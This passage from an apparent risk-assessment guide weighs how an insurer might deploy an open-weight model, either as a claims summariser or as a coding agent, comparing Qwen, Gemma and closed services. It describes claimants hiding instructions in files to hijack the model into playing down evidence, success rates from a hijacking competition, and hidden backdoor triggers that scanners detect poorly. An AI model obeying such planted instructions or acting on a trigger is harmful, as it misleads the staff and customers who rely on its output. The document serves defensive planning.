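None of these measures stops a plausible wrong answer. Suppose a summary says that a customer reported water damage on March 12, but the file says March 21, by which time the policy had expired. The summary contains no hostile code and goes to the right employee over an approved connection. The company can require the model to link each statement to its source page, have staff check a random sample, and keep people responsible for important decisions. Comparing two models' answers also catches some mistakes, though models trained on similar data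 may make the same ones.

### Two uses of the same model

Suppose an insurer has downloaded Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba's account, and the model's files have passed every check. The claims department wants the model to summarise 2,000 claim files a day, without tools or internet access. The software department wants to use it as a coding agent that reads requests and web pages, writes changes to the claims system, and releases them to customers without waiting for a person to approve them.

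The model has the same weaknesses in both uses. Both involve reading text from strangers, so an attacker can try to hijack either one. The summariser might face more attempts, because a claimant could gain money by hiding an instruction to play down the evidence against their claim.

If each system encountered 60 hidden instructions a year and 5% of them worked, there would be about three successful attacks a year on each system. The 5% is based on the 4.8% success rate against Kimi K2 in the public hijacking competition, because no comparable figure is available for this Qwen model. The attacks on the summariser would produce about three misleading summaries among the 500,000 it writes in 250 working days. Any one of the attacks on the coding agent could give an outsider access to the entire claims database.

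The insurer could reduce the danger by requiring a person to approve each change, choosing a more robust model, or doing both. In this table, the reviewer catches nine out of ten malicious changes, and a tenth as many attacks succeed against the more robust model.

| Coding agent | Attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5% | 95% |
| With review | 0.5% | 26% |
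| More robust model, no review | 0.5% | 26% |
| More robust model and review | 0.05% | 3% |

These numbers are assumptions, and so is the independence of each attempt. A skilled attacker would also write code to get past a reviewer. Still, under these assumptions, an ordinary human review adds as much protection as making the model ten times harder to hijack.

The insurer cannot calculate the chance of a hidden trigger in the same way, because nobody knows how common triggers are and scanners give only weak evidence. But it can compare what a trigger could do in each system.

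| | Summariser | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of ordinary mistakes | High over a year | High over a year |
| Likelihood of a successful hijack | High over a year | High over a year |
| Reach of one failure | Usually one claim | Possibly every customer |
| Main remaining risk | A wrong summary that a clerk believes | A flaw that looks like normal code |
| Decision | Approve with conditions | Reject as proposed, and approve a restricted version |

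For the summariser, the insurer keeps the server on an isolated network and requires a clerk to open the original file before rejecting a claim or approving a large payment. Staff also check 50 random summaries a day. If a fault affected 1% of summaries, they would have about a 92% chance of seeing an example within five days, provided they recognised it. They would probably never see a trigger that affected one summary in 100,000, because it would appear only about five times a year and the checks cover 2.5% of files. The insurer accepts this risk because each case affects a single claim and a clerk may still notice the error.

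The restricted coding agent works in a temporary environment that the company deletes after each task. It has a copy of the code, invented customer records, and an internal copy of the web pages it needs. It can propose a change but not release it. After a programmer approves the change, a separate system with its own credentials releases it to 1% of customers first and can undo it within minutes.

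A flaw could still pass review and reach customers. The insurer might accept that risk for the page listing office opening hours, but ask for a second reviewer for changes involving logins or payments. After six months it will know how many proposals reviewers rejected and how many flaws they found later. If the record is good, the agent could release changes to the opening hours without approval.

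### Repeating the decision with other models

Now suppose the insurer considers an American open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 4, or a closed model available only through the developer's online service.

| Risk | Qwen, self-hosted | Gemma, self-hosted | Closed online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts leave the company | No, if it closes the side paths | The same | Yes, with every request |
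| Hostile files or server bugs | The company has to check | The same | The provider has to check, and the company relies on its word |
| Hidden trigger | Scanners give weak evidence | The same | The company cannot scan the weights |
| Agent hijacking | The company has to test | The same | The same, though some closed models resist much better |
| US restrictions on Chinese AI | Possible | Unlikely, if no parent model is Chinese | Unlikely, on the same condition |
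| Provider changes or withdraws the model in use | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | Can happen |

Switching to Gemma would remove most of the legal risk that comes from Qwen's origin, and probably most refusals on topics sensitive in China. The insurer would still need the same file checks, server updates and hijacking tests. If it chose a different American model, it would also need to check which model that one was built from, since many of Nvidia's Nemotron models started from Qwen weights. Choosing an American developer also doesn't guarantee that its next model will have open weights. Axios reports that Meta, long the main American open-weight developer, released Muse Spark without its weights, although by August Nolan again counted Meta among the notable American open-model developers.

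With a closed service, the insurer no longer has to worry about pickle files or the security of its own inference server. But it has to send its claim files, including medical records, to another company, and it can't put the summariser on an isolated network.

The provider or a government can also cut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos models after US authorities told it to suspend foreign access, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic faces more scrutiny ahead of IPO*. The suspension was brief, but a foreign insurer relying on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement that week. The same outlet, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved models for Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's terms. Goldman Sachs had taken a similar step in April, according to Crosman (2026), *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong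 staff from using Claude*.

Closed tools can raise security concerns too. Hale (2026) reports in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had been tracking whether people were using it from China. Unlike model weights, Claude Code includes software that runs on the user's computer and can collect information about its environment.

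For the summariser, the insurer would probably prefer Qwen or Gemma to the closed service. The closed service might write better summaries, but clerks can catch many of the mistakes, and a self-hosted model lets the insurer keep medical records on its own network. The legal difference between Qwen and Gemma matters less here, because the summariser has no tools and so the insurer could replace it fairly quickly.

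The choice is less clear for the coding agent. In the hijacking competition, about a tenth as many attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust closed model, as against Kimi K2. That difference could justify sending source code to an outside provider if the code contains no passwords or customer data. But some closed models did worse than Kimi K2, so the insurer has to test the particular model it would use. Even with a model as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, there would be a 26% chance of a successful attack within a year if nobody reviewed the changes. The insurer should refuse direct access to production for all three.
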